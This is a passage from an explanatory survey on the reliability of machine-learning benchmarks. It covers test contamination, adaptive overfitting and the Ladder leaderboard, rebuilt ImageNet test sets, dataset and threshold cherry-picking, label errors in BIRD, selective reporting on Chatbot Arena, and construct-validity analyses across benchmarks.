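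Several newer models did worse on GSM1k than on the older GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. For a model that scores about 80%, a gap of up to 3 points could be due to chance, but the largest drops are well beyond that. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old test, while the leading models of the time showed little or no difference. Even the models with large drops had some real ability. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

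Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Leaked items therefore probably explain only part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

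### How much leaked items raise scores

In an experiment, researchers can control exactly what leaks. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data. They repeated some questions more often than others and left out 10,000. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the amount recommended by the influential Chinchilla rule.

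| Model size (parameters) | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test data raised the largest model's accuracy by almost 16 points. But the effect shrinks as the amount of other training text grows. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, but had no measurable gain at 15 times the recommended amount. Most current models train on far more text than the rule recommends.

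The effect shrinks because models forget. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in training and then continued with five times the recommended amount of clean text, even the effect of 144 copies disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment a year later and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still detectable after the same amount of further training. Both results suggest that a leak early in training matters less than one near the end, when the model has little time left to forget.

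Developers usually fine-tune a model at the end of training, on a much smaller set of examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with and without leaked benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when three full copies of each were added to 10,000 clean examples, and 42.5% when it was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples alone. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, a larger gain than the leak produced.

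Leaks can also raise scores on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four paraphrases of each item in half of MuSR, a benchmark of story-based reasoning puzzles. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. They estimated that real training data also contains four copies of a leaked item per 10,000 examples. But because they paraphrased 125 items at once, MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the examples, so some of the gain may come from practice with that type of puzzle. Either way, deleting the leaked items from the test would not remove the whole advantage.

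### When a leak changes the order

A leak that helps every model equally raises the scores but does not change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 80% of new items and model B solves 75%. If both have memorised the same 20% of the test, A scores 84% and B scores 80%. If only B has memorised those items, both score 80%, and any larger leak would put B ahead.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether contamination changes how models rank. They ranked 47 public models on 3,691 items from four benchmarks, then ranked them again on paraphrases of the same items, where remembering the exact wording should help less. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

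Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the benchmark's original items over both the paraphrases and the new items. The largest advantage was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

To check that the method could detect a serious leak, Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test set. Two of them fell 10 and 17 places when the questions were reworded. A model trained on the paraphrases did not fall, so a developer could avoid detection by training on reworded questions, though not if the test used new ones.

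The 47 models date from 2024 or earlier and differ widely in ability. A high correlation is easy to get with such a group, because even a large leak will not lift a very weak model above a very strong one. Among a few closely matched models, one large leak could affect the ranking much more, and ERNIE's results show that leaks can still be very uneven in late 2026.

### Why repeated use weakens the usual guarantee

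Adaptive overfitting can happen even if no test item ever leaks. If researchers choose *k* methods before seeing any scores, probability theory limits how misleading the scores on *n* independent test items can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the limit for an error larger than ε in any of the scores:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

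Without the *k*, the right-hand side bounds the chance of a large error for one method. Multiplying by *k* bounds the chance that at least one of the *k* methods has a large error. Solving for ε shows that the likely error grows only as √(log *k* / *n*). With 10,000 items and 1,000 methods, this is √(6.9/10,000), or about 2.6 percentage points. With a million methods, it would be only 3.7 points.

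This limit no longer applies once researchers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Hardt (2015) recalls in *The reusable holdout* a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until they find one linked to acne. The formula can handle that problem because the list of colours is fixed in advance, whereas in adaptive work the list depends on the results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the formula would have to cover every method researchers might have tried if the earlier results had been different. If researchers learn only "better" or "worse" from each score, there are about a million possible histories after 20 scores. After *k* scores there are 2*ᵏ*, and putting that number in place of *k* in the formula makes the error grow as √(*k*/*n*). For the same 10,000 items and 1,000 methods, the error is about 32 points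 instead of 2.6.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces this kind of growth. Suppose a contestant with no model submits 1,000 sets of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each scores close to 50%, and the best scores about 51.6%. The contestant then keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of the kept sets is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote combines those small advantages. It scores about 57% on this test, but the contestant would still score about 50% on new questions.

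The formulas leave out constant factors, which is why the attack gains 7 points rather than 32. The gain still grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions would roughly double it.

### The Ladder

The attack works because the leaderboard gives the contestant an exact score for every submission. To limit this information, Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for a submission that scores 80.6% and 81% for one that scores 81.4%.

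With that margin, a contestant's displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions they make. This greatly reduces the number of possible histories. The error of the best displayed score then scales as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, or about 12 points in the same example, again ignoring constant factors. That error is still large, but the guarantee holds for any strategy, including a deliberate attack, and a million submissions would raise the error to only 13 points. The guarantee assumes one account per contestant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a contestant had ten accounts, the organisers could need about ten times as many test items for the same accuracy.

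In a simulation with 4,000 test labels, an ordinary leaderboard greatly overestimated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest had little overfitting to begin with.

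Dwork and colleagues proposed a similar tool for analysts who have both a training set and a test set. It reports a number from the test set only when the training result is misleading. Otherwise it only confirms that the two results agree, so the analyst learns very little about the test set.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the test sets

Thousands of papers used the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade without a Ladder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether this reuse had done damage. They took new images from the original sources, restricted the ImageNet images to a similar period and followed the original labelling instructions. The table shows a few of the models they tested.

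| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
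| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on new test images for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on new ones for ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Sampling error was only about 1 point, so it can't explain the drops. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting or a difference between the old and new images.

Recht and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing older and newer models. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the old test set, newer models should have benefited more from this, and their lead should have shrunk on new images. Instead, their lead grew, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponding to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Models scored almost the same as before when the researchers used only the easiest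 of the images they had collected, so the new images were probably just harder. A harder test also widens the gaps between models that were near the maximum score, which could hide a little overfitting, but not enough to explain drops of 11 points or more.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred Kaggle competitions. In each, contestants could check their scores on one part of the test data throughout the contest, while a separate part, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had prizes to win.

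Ordinary research is much less dangerous than the voting attack because researchers don't choose methods just to extract information about the test labels. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### Why rankings can outlast scores

Changing the test set often affects all models similarly. If the new images are harder, every model loses accuracy, and the ranking changes only where some models lose much more than others. Good models also tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually easy test set raises all their scores together. Blum and Hardt saw this among the 50 best submissions in the Kaggle contest they studied.

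Salaudeen and Hardt used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to test how far a ranking carries over to another dataset. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, they made it as different from ImageNet as possible in everything except size. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known methods from scratch on ImageNot, each of which had improved results on ImageNet. The methods produced similar gains on ImageNot and ranked in the same order. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet came from better methods and not from quirks of its images, although the ranking covers only six methods.

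However, the experiment compared training methods on the same data, whereas a language-model leaderboard compares finished models trained on different web text. One model's training data may contain far more material like the test than another's. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam and beats a better one who hasn't. The stability of ImageNet rankings is therefore little help in judging whether a language model owes its rank to better learning or to more preparation.

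The essay's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 70%, but after fine-tuning on the same 5,000 problems A scores 82% and B 86%. A's original lead probably came from more training on similar problems. A company that plans to train the model on its own data should choose B, while one that will use it as is should still choose A, provided that A's lead also holds on new items. However, outsiders can't fine-tune models whose developers don't allow it, and fine-tuning on the same problems doesn't remove test answers that a model has memorised.

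## How researchers fit their methods to a benchmark

A method can become better suited to a benchmark than to the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, even if no answers have leaked and nobody intends to mislead. To compare methods, researchers choose datasets, tune settings, decide how to run the evaluation and select which results to publish. Each choice can be defensible and still favour one method, and the published table rarely shows how the results would have differed under other choices.

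### Choosing the datasets

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method often looks superior because researchers in its field happened to adopt tasks that suit it. They re-averaged the scores of 55 language models on SuperGLUE over every possible subset of its eight language tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produce six different winners and nearly 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variations on the same kind of network, so their scores may have been close to begin with.

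The pattern also appears outside language. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, the rankings of 32 models on individual tasks had an average Kendall's coefficient of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the coefficient was negative. The benchmark's average depends on which tasks it includes, as it did with the mix of anomaly types.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much someone can favor a particular method by choosing which datasets to test on. They tested 13 methods for predicting the next values of a time series and, for each one, looked for the datasets on which it ranked highest. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets.

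- With three datasets, 7 of the 13 methods (54%) could come first and 12 (92%) could make the top three.
- With four datasets, 6 methods (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could make the top three.
- With six datasets, 10 methods could still make the top three.

One of the methods, a transformer called Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but it could come first in a comparison that used five of those datasets.

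These percentages describe what researchers could find by searching through hundreds of subsets, not how often they do so. Someone who picks datasets without looking at the results will get a less favorable answer, but it will still be unreliable if they use only a few datasets. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

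Readers usually can't tell whether researchers chose datasets because their method did well on them or for some innocent reason. Dau and colleagues, who made a useless method look good on 20 chosen datasets, point to papers that report results on 22 datasets from the UCR classification archive, or on 48 of the 85 it then had, without explaining the selection. Accuracy may have played no part in those selections.

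### Tuning with the test labels

Many anomaly detection papers pick the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data. Suppose a detector scores a pump's readings in January and July, and each month has ten faulty readings. In January, the faulty readings score about 6 and no normal reading scores above 5. July is hotter, so the faulty readings score about 9, and 40 normal readings score between 6 and 8. Thresholds of 5.5 for January and 8.5 for July give an F1 of 1 in both months.

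An operator has to set the threshold before the faults happen. If it stays at 5.5, the detector raises 40 false alarms and ten correct ones in July, so precision is 0.20 and F1 is 0.33. The perfect score shows that some threshold separates faulty from normal readings in each month, but not that anyone could have found it before the faults happened. Computing the area under the ROC curve separately for each month would hide the same problem.

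Other settings also affect the score. Coulaud and colleagues ran their plain autoencoder on the TSB-AD test series with 54 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the length of the stretches it reconstructs. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, compared with 0.37 for Sub-PCA, the simple method that had led the benchmark. Of the 54 combinations, 33 beat Sub-PCA, 16 lost to it and 5 tied, so a paper could use correct numbers to report that the autoencoder is either better or worse than Sub-PCA.

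Coulaud and colleagues tuned on 48 other series, without using the test labels. The combination they picked scored 0.47 on the test series, the top of the range, so using the test labels to choose would have gained them almost nothing. It can gain much more when the test set is small, or when researchers tune separately for each series, as Wu and Keogh did on purpose with their one line of code. Tuning on other series also requires labels, which the owner of a new pump may not have. For that user, the average score over reasonable settings, which Bouman and colleagues reported, predicts performance better than the best score does.

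Researchers can also tune their own method carefully and run competing methods with default settings. Dehghani and colleagues recount that comparisons with weak baselines led to a decade of stagnation in information retrieval, the study of search engines. Each new method beat a baseline, but often one that was already worse than the best available.

### Changing a detail of the evaluation

Some choices look too minor to mention. One is whether a reconstruction-based detector's windows lie end to end or overlap, which made a large difference to the plain autoencoder. The anomaly score of the reading at time *t* is the average squared error over the set of windows, *W*, that contain it:

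$$s_t = \frac{1}{|W_t|} \sum_{w \in W_t} \big(x_t - \hat{x}_t^{(w)}\big)^2$$

With windows of 96 readings that advance one reading at a time, most readings get 96 reconstructions. Averaging them makes the score depend less on whether a reading falls at the edge or in the middle of a window. It also takes about 96 times as much computation at this stage.

Coulaud and colleagues evaluated seven models both ways in their 2026 study. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on the 350 test series, with ranks in parentheses.

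| Model | End-to-end windows | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.37 (1) | 0.47 (1) |
| Transformer | 0.36 (2) | 0.38 (4) |
| FEDFormer (transformer) | 0.34 (3) | 0.37 (5=) |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.33 (4=) | 0.42 (2) |
| AutoFormer (transformer) | 0.33 (4=) | 0.35 (7) |
| TimesNet (convolutional) | 0.32 (6) | 0.41 (3) |
| PCA reconstruction | 0.31 (7) | 0.37 (5=) |

Overlapping windows helped every model, but some more than others. DLinear trails two of the three transformers when the windows are end-to-end but beats all three when they overlap, and TimesNet rises from sixth to third. A researcher using end-to-end windows, as several recent benchmarks do, could reasonably have concluded that transformers suit this problem better than a linear model.

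Part of the unequal gain may come from another setting, the window length. After tuning, the autoencoder, DLinear and TimesNet used windows of 96 readings, while the transformers used windows of 32 and so had fewer reconstructions to average.

Other details change the scores but barely affect the ranking. On the UCR Anomaly Archive, the usual rule counts an answer as correct if it is near the anomaly. When Coulaud and colleagues required the answer to be inside the anomaly, the autoencoder's score fell from 53.1% to 43.0% and DLinear's from 38.3% to 25.0%, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Researchers can't easily predict which details will matter, so a paper needs to state them all.

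### Learning the annotators' habits

A method can also adapt to the mistakes in an answer key. Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a program can turn an ordinary question into a database query in SQL. The grader runs the program's query and a reference query and compares the results. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random tasks from the public development set of BIRD, a leading text-to-SQL benchmark, and found errors in 68. An expert review by the BIRD team in November 2025 had left the errors in 47 of those tasks uncorrected.

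Their automated auditor, also called SALUS, has four language models write queries for each task. It combines several signs of conflict with the reference and learns which model to trust on which kind of query. It flagged 37.2% of the 1,534 tasks in the development set. On the hand-checked sample, it flagged 86% of the faulty tasks and 9% of the sound ones, so the estimated share of faulty tasks is:

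$$\frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37$$

The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 43%.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated how large a lead must be to remain after the answer key is corrected. Correcting one task changes the gap between two systems by at most two points, when one system gains a point and the other loses one. If all of the roughly 564 faulty tasks had that effect, each in a random direction, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. A lead would have to reach 5.09 percentage points to be reliable at the 95% level, and the top system leads each of the next 20 by less than that.

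That threshold is a worst case, as they acknowledge. Similar systems often give the same answer, in which case a correction moves both scores together. If only a third of the corrections changed the gap, each by one task, a lead of about 1.5 points would be enough.

BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, whose labels outsiders can't inspect. If those labels were clean and the development ranking were as noisy as the calculation suggests, closely matched systems should often swap places between the two sets. For the top 30 systems, Zhou and colleagues expected about 71% of pairs to keep their order (a Kendall's coefficient of 0.41), but about 83% did (a coefficient of 0.664).

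They think this is consistent with both sets containing the same kinds of error. For example, if the annotators often forgot to remove duplicate rows from a result, a system that copied this habit would score higher on both sets, and its lead would look like a confirmed advantage.

But the finding has other explanations. The expected 0.41 depends on the worst-case noise calculation, so many small leads on the development set may be real. The two sets may also contain similar questions, in which case a system that is good at them would lead on both even if every label were right. Zhou and colleagues mention differences between the sets and variation specific to each. An audit of the hidden labels would be the most direct way to find out which explanation is right.

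### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a company trains 27 variants of a model that are all equally good, with a true score of 70, and measures each with a standard error of 1 point. Some will score above 70 by luck. The probability that a given variant is less than *x* standard errors too high is Φ(*x*), the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability that all *n* are is Φ(*x*)*ⁿ*. With φ as the normal density, the average score of the best variant is:

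$$70 + \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

For *n* = 27 the integral is about 2.0, so the company can expect to publish a score of 72. The best variant's score will be at least 1 point too high about 99% of the time. The bias is proportional to the standard error and grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.6 points with two to 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. Picking the best random seed inflates scores in the same way, as Lyu's repeated tries on anomaly metrics showed.

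In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the noise, the best measured score is about 2.8 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is real, so the winner would be expected to score about 1.4 points above the average on a fresh test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over its opponent wins about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

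*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena under false names and published a score only for the model they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google in early 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they say Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

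They also tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but it shows that luck alone can move a model several places when scores are close. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

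The paper's simulation is less convincing because one passage gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants and another gives it as about 50 points from 20 variants.

Arena replied that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gave an advantage of about 11 points, which shrank as new votes arrived. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, argues that the critics confused lucky variants with better ones, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

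The expected-maximum calculation explains much of the disagreement over the size of the bias. A bias of 11 points from 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5 points. The scores in Singh and colleagues' experiment had standard errors of about 11 points, which would make the best of 27 equal variants score about 22 points too high. Either standard error is plausible, depending on the number of votes. New votes remove the bias gradually. Adding 2,000 unbiased votes to 3,000 votes with a bias of 11 points, for example, leaves a bias of roughly 6.6 points.

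A variant can be better at winning votes without being better at much else, although the operators are right that choosing a better variant is different from choosing a lucky one. In April 2025, Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to be different from the version that the public could download. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the public version.

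Developers can also learn from the prompts that visitors enter. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result does not carry over directly to human votes. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve on one style of prompt without improving much in general.

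In July 2025, Arena introduced a new weighting of votes to balance models that appear at different rates, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they received enough votes after release. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had complained that 205 of 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in votes.

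Arena did not adopt their main proposals to publish every private result and limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Under its policy, all developers can test several variants, with no fixed limit, and Arena sends the results only to the developer. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

### Ideas that don't suit the standard test

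A standard benchmark can influence which methods researchers develop. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers ask for results on the usual datasets, so researchers learn to include those datasets whether or not they fit the research question. Dehghani and colleagues also found that every paper with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models used GLUE.

Dehghani and colleagues count seven of GLUE's eight tasks as requiring a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Transformers are well suited to this because they can relate every word of one text to every word of the other. Dehghani's team suggests that a different but equally sensible set of tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks for language.

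A new kind of model has to compete with older ones that benefit from years of tricks for raising benchmark scores. Researchers found, for example, that training first on MNLI raises scores on some of GLUE's smaller tasks, and the practice became standard. A new model that can't use such tricks starts at a disadvantage, even if it would do better after the same amount of work. Its inventors may drop the idea or fail to get it published.

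This argument is plausible but hard to test, because abandoned ideas leave little record. The ImageNot experiment provides little evidence against it, because it tested only methods that had already succeeded on ImageNet, not ideas that researchers abandoned because of ImageNet.

### What a shared target prevents

Lacking a standard benchmark also causes problems, as Dehghani and colleagues describe for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Popular datasets such as MovieLens have no standard division into training and test data and no agreed metric, so each paper can choose its own. In one case, two papers that used different metrics ranked the same methods in opposite order.

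Researchers who use the Atari video game benchmark don't all follow the same procedure. Some use 49 games and others 57, some end a training episode when the player loses a life and others when the game is over, and some tune the settings separately for each game. These differences make results hard to compare across papers, and researchers can settle on the setup that suits their method without noticing.

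A fixed benchmark prevents researchers from choosing their own datasets and, if its rules are detailed enough, from choosing most of the protocol. It does much less to limit tuning and selective reporting, and it adds to the pressure against unusual ideas. A shared benchmark still seems better than none for checking claims about competing methods, provided that reviewers don't require first place for publication. One major language conference has told its reviewers that failing to beat the best existing score is not a valid reason to reject a paper.

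Researchers can limit the remaining freedom by choosing their design and analysis before running the study. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) recommends this, but notes that readers can't check when researchers made those choices. A dated public plan would give readers a record to check, although researchers could still run the experiments before writing it.

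Disclosing the number of runs takes less work. Coulaud and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried, the criterion for choosing among them and the number of seeds. If readers know that a score is the best of 27, with a standard error of 1 point, they can tell that up to about 2 points of it may be luck. Subtracting the full 2 points would be too large a correction if the variants differed in true performance.

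Hidden tests prevent researchers from tuning directly on the labels, though repeated submissions still reveal some information about them. Hidden tests don't help if their labels contain the same mistakes as the public ones, which may be true of BIRD. Getting new prompts every day did not prevent selective reporting on Arena. The bias from picking a lucky variant disappears only if the published score comes entirely from data collected after the choice, so Arena would have to discard the earlier votes instead of adding new ones to them.

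## Testing validity by comparing benchmarks with each other

A benchmark can have correct labels, fair grading and no leaked answers and still measure something other than the property it is named for. Researchers can check for this by comparing its ranking of models with the rankings from other benchmarks. Its ranking should agree well with those of benchmarks for the same construct (convergent evidence) and less well with those of benchmarks for other constructs (discriminant evidence).

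### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a systematic way to make these comparisons. Researchers measure every construct (or "trait") by every method and then correlate the scores with one another. In this invented example, researchers give a large group of models four tests, one for each combination of two constructs and two answer formats.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Knowledge, multiple choice | Knowledge, written |
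|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.80 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The diagonal gives each test's reliability, which is its correlation with a repeat of itself. The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.60 despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence requires this correlation to be higher than those between reasoning and knowledge tests, which are 0.38 when the tests share a format and 0.18 when they don't. The difference between 0.38 and 0.18 is a format effect, which could arise because some models are good at ruling out wrong options whatever the subject.

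The numbers come from a simple model in which the construct accounts for a share *c* of the variance in each score, the format for a share *f*, and random error for the rest. If the two constructs correlate at *r* and the formats are unrelated, the correlations are:

- *c* for the same construct in different formats;
- *cr* + *f* for different constructs in the same format;
- *cr* for different constructs in different formats.

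The table uses *c* = 0.6, *f* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3. Swapping the values of *c* and *f* gives tests that mostly measure format. The two reasoning tests then correlate at 0.20 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.66.

Good tests can also fail this comparison. The correlation for a shared construct exceeds the one for a shared format only if *f* is less than *c*(1 − *r*). If reasoning and knowledge correlate at *r* = 0.9 among the models tested, a format effect of just 6% of the variance cancels the difference.

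### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies this reasoning to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. It tests 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

Nobody designed these benchmarks to cover every combination of construct and format, and many have only loose descriptions of what they measure. The researchers therefore sorted them into 11 concepts, based mainly on the benchmarks' own descriptions. For example, they classed both a benchmark described as testing "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset" as safety detection.

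The researchers dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four of these, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. On the other four, models lost marks for the form of their answers. For example, the prompt for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, required a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

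For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair. On the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they also used a simpler version of the item response model that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. The probability that model *m* answers item *i* correctly is:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here θ is ability and *b* is difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and used the area under the ROC curve to compare how well the two versions predicted them. If separate abilities barely improve the prediction, one ability is enough to explain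 the answers on both benchmarks.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Apart from summarisation, which did stand out, the average correlation between benchmarks of different capabilities was within 0.01 of the average for benchmarks of the same capability. The pattern was similar for individual answers, where using separate abilities for the two benchmarks in a pair raised the area under the curve by only 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 when both tested reasoning.

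So the scores provide no evidence that these benchmarks measure two different things, but that does not make them bad tests. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because both increase with age, but this does not mean that a reading test measures foot size. Model size has a somewhat similar effect in a group that ranges from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, since larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. If reasoning and knowledge scores each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have no other connection, they will still correlate with each other at 0.49. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for a general ability of this kind.

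### Factor models and model size

A factor model tries to explain scores on many benchmarks with a few unobserved abilities, called factors:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is its factor scores and *e* is the error. The loadings in *L* measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If two mathematics benchmarks are valid, both should load on the same factor, and a history quiz should load on it less strongly.

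Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) fitted a factor model to 29 language models' results on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The three factors explained 82% of the variance and correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a language model strong in one ability was often strong in the others.

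Models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language modelling scores (−0.50). This is some evidence that the abilities are separate, because a single general ability would not be expected to produce correlations with opposite signs. The evidence is limited, though, because 29 models are very few for 27 tasks and the factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90.

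Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at the effect of model size more directly, using 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains after size is accounted for.

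Kearns then proposed a model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. This model relates capabilities to scores with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. The largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. But a version with the curve and without size produced almost the same shares, so the drop seems to come from the curve and not from separating size from capability.

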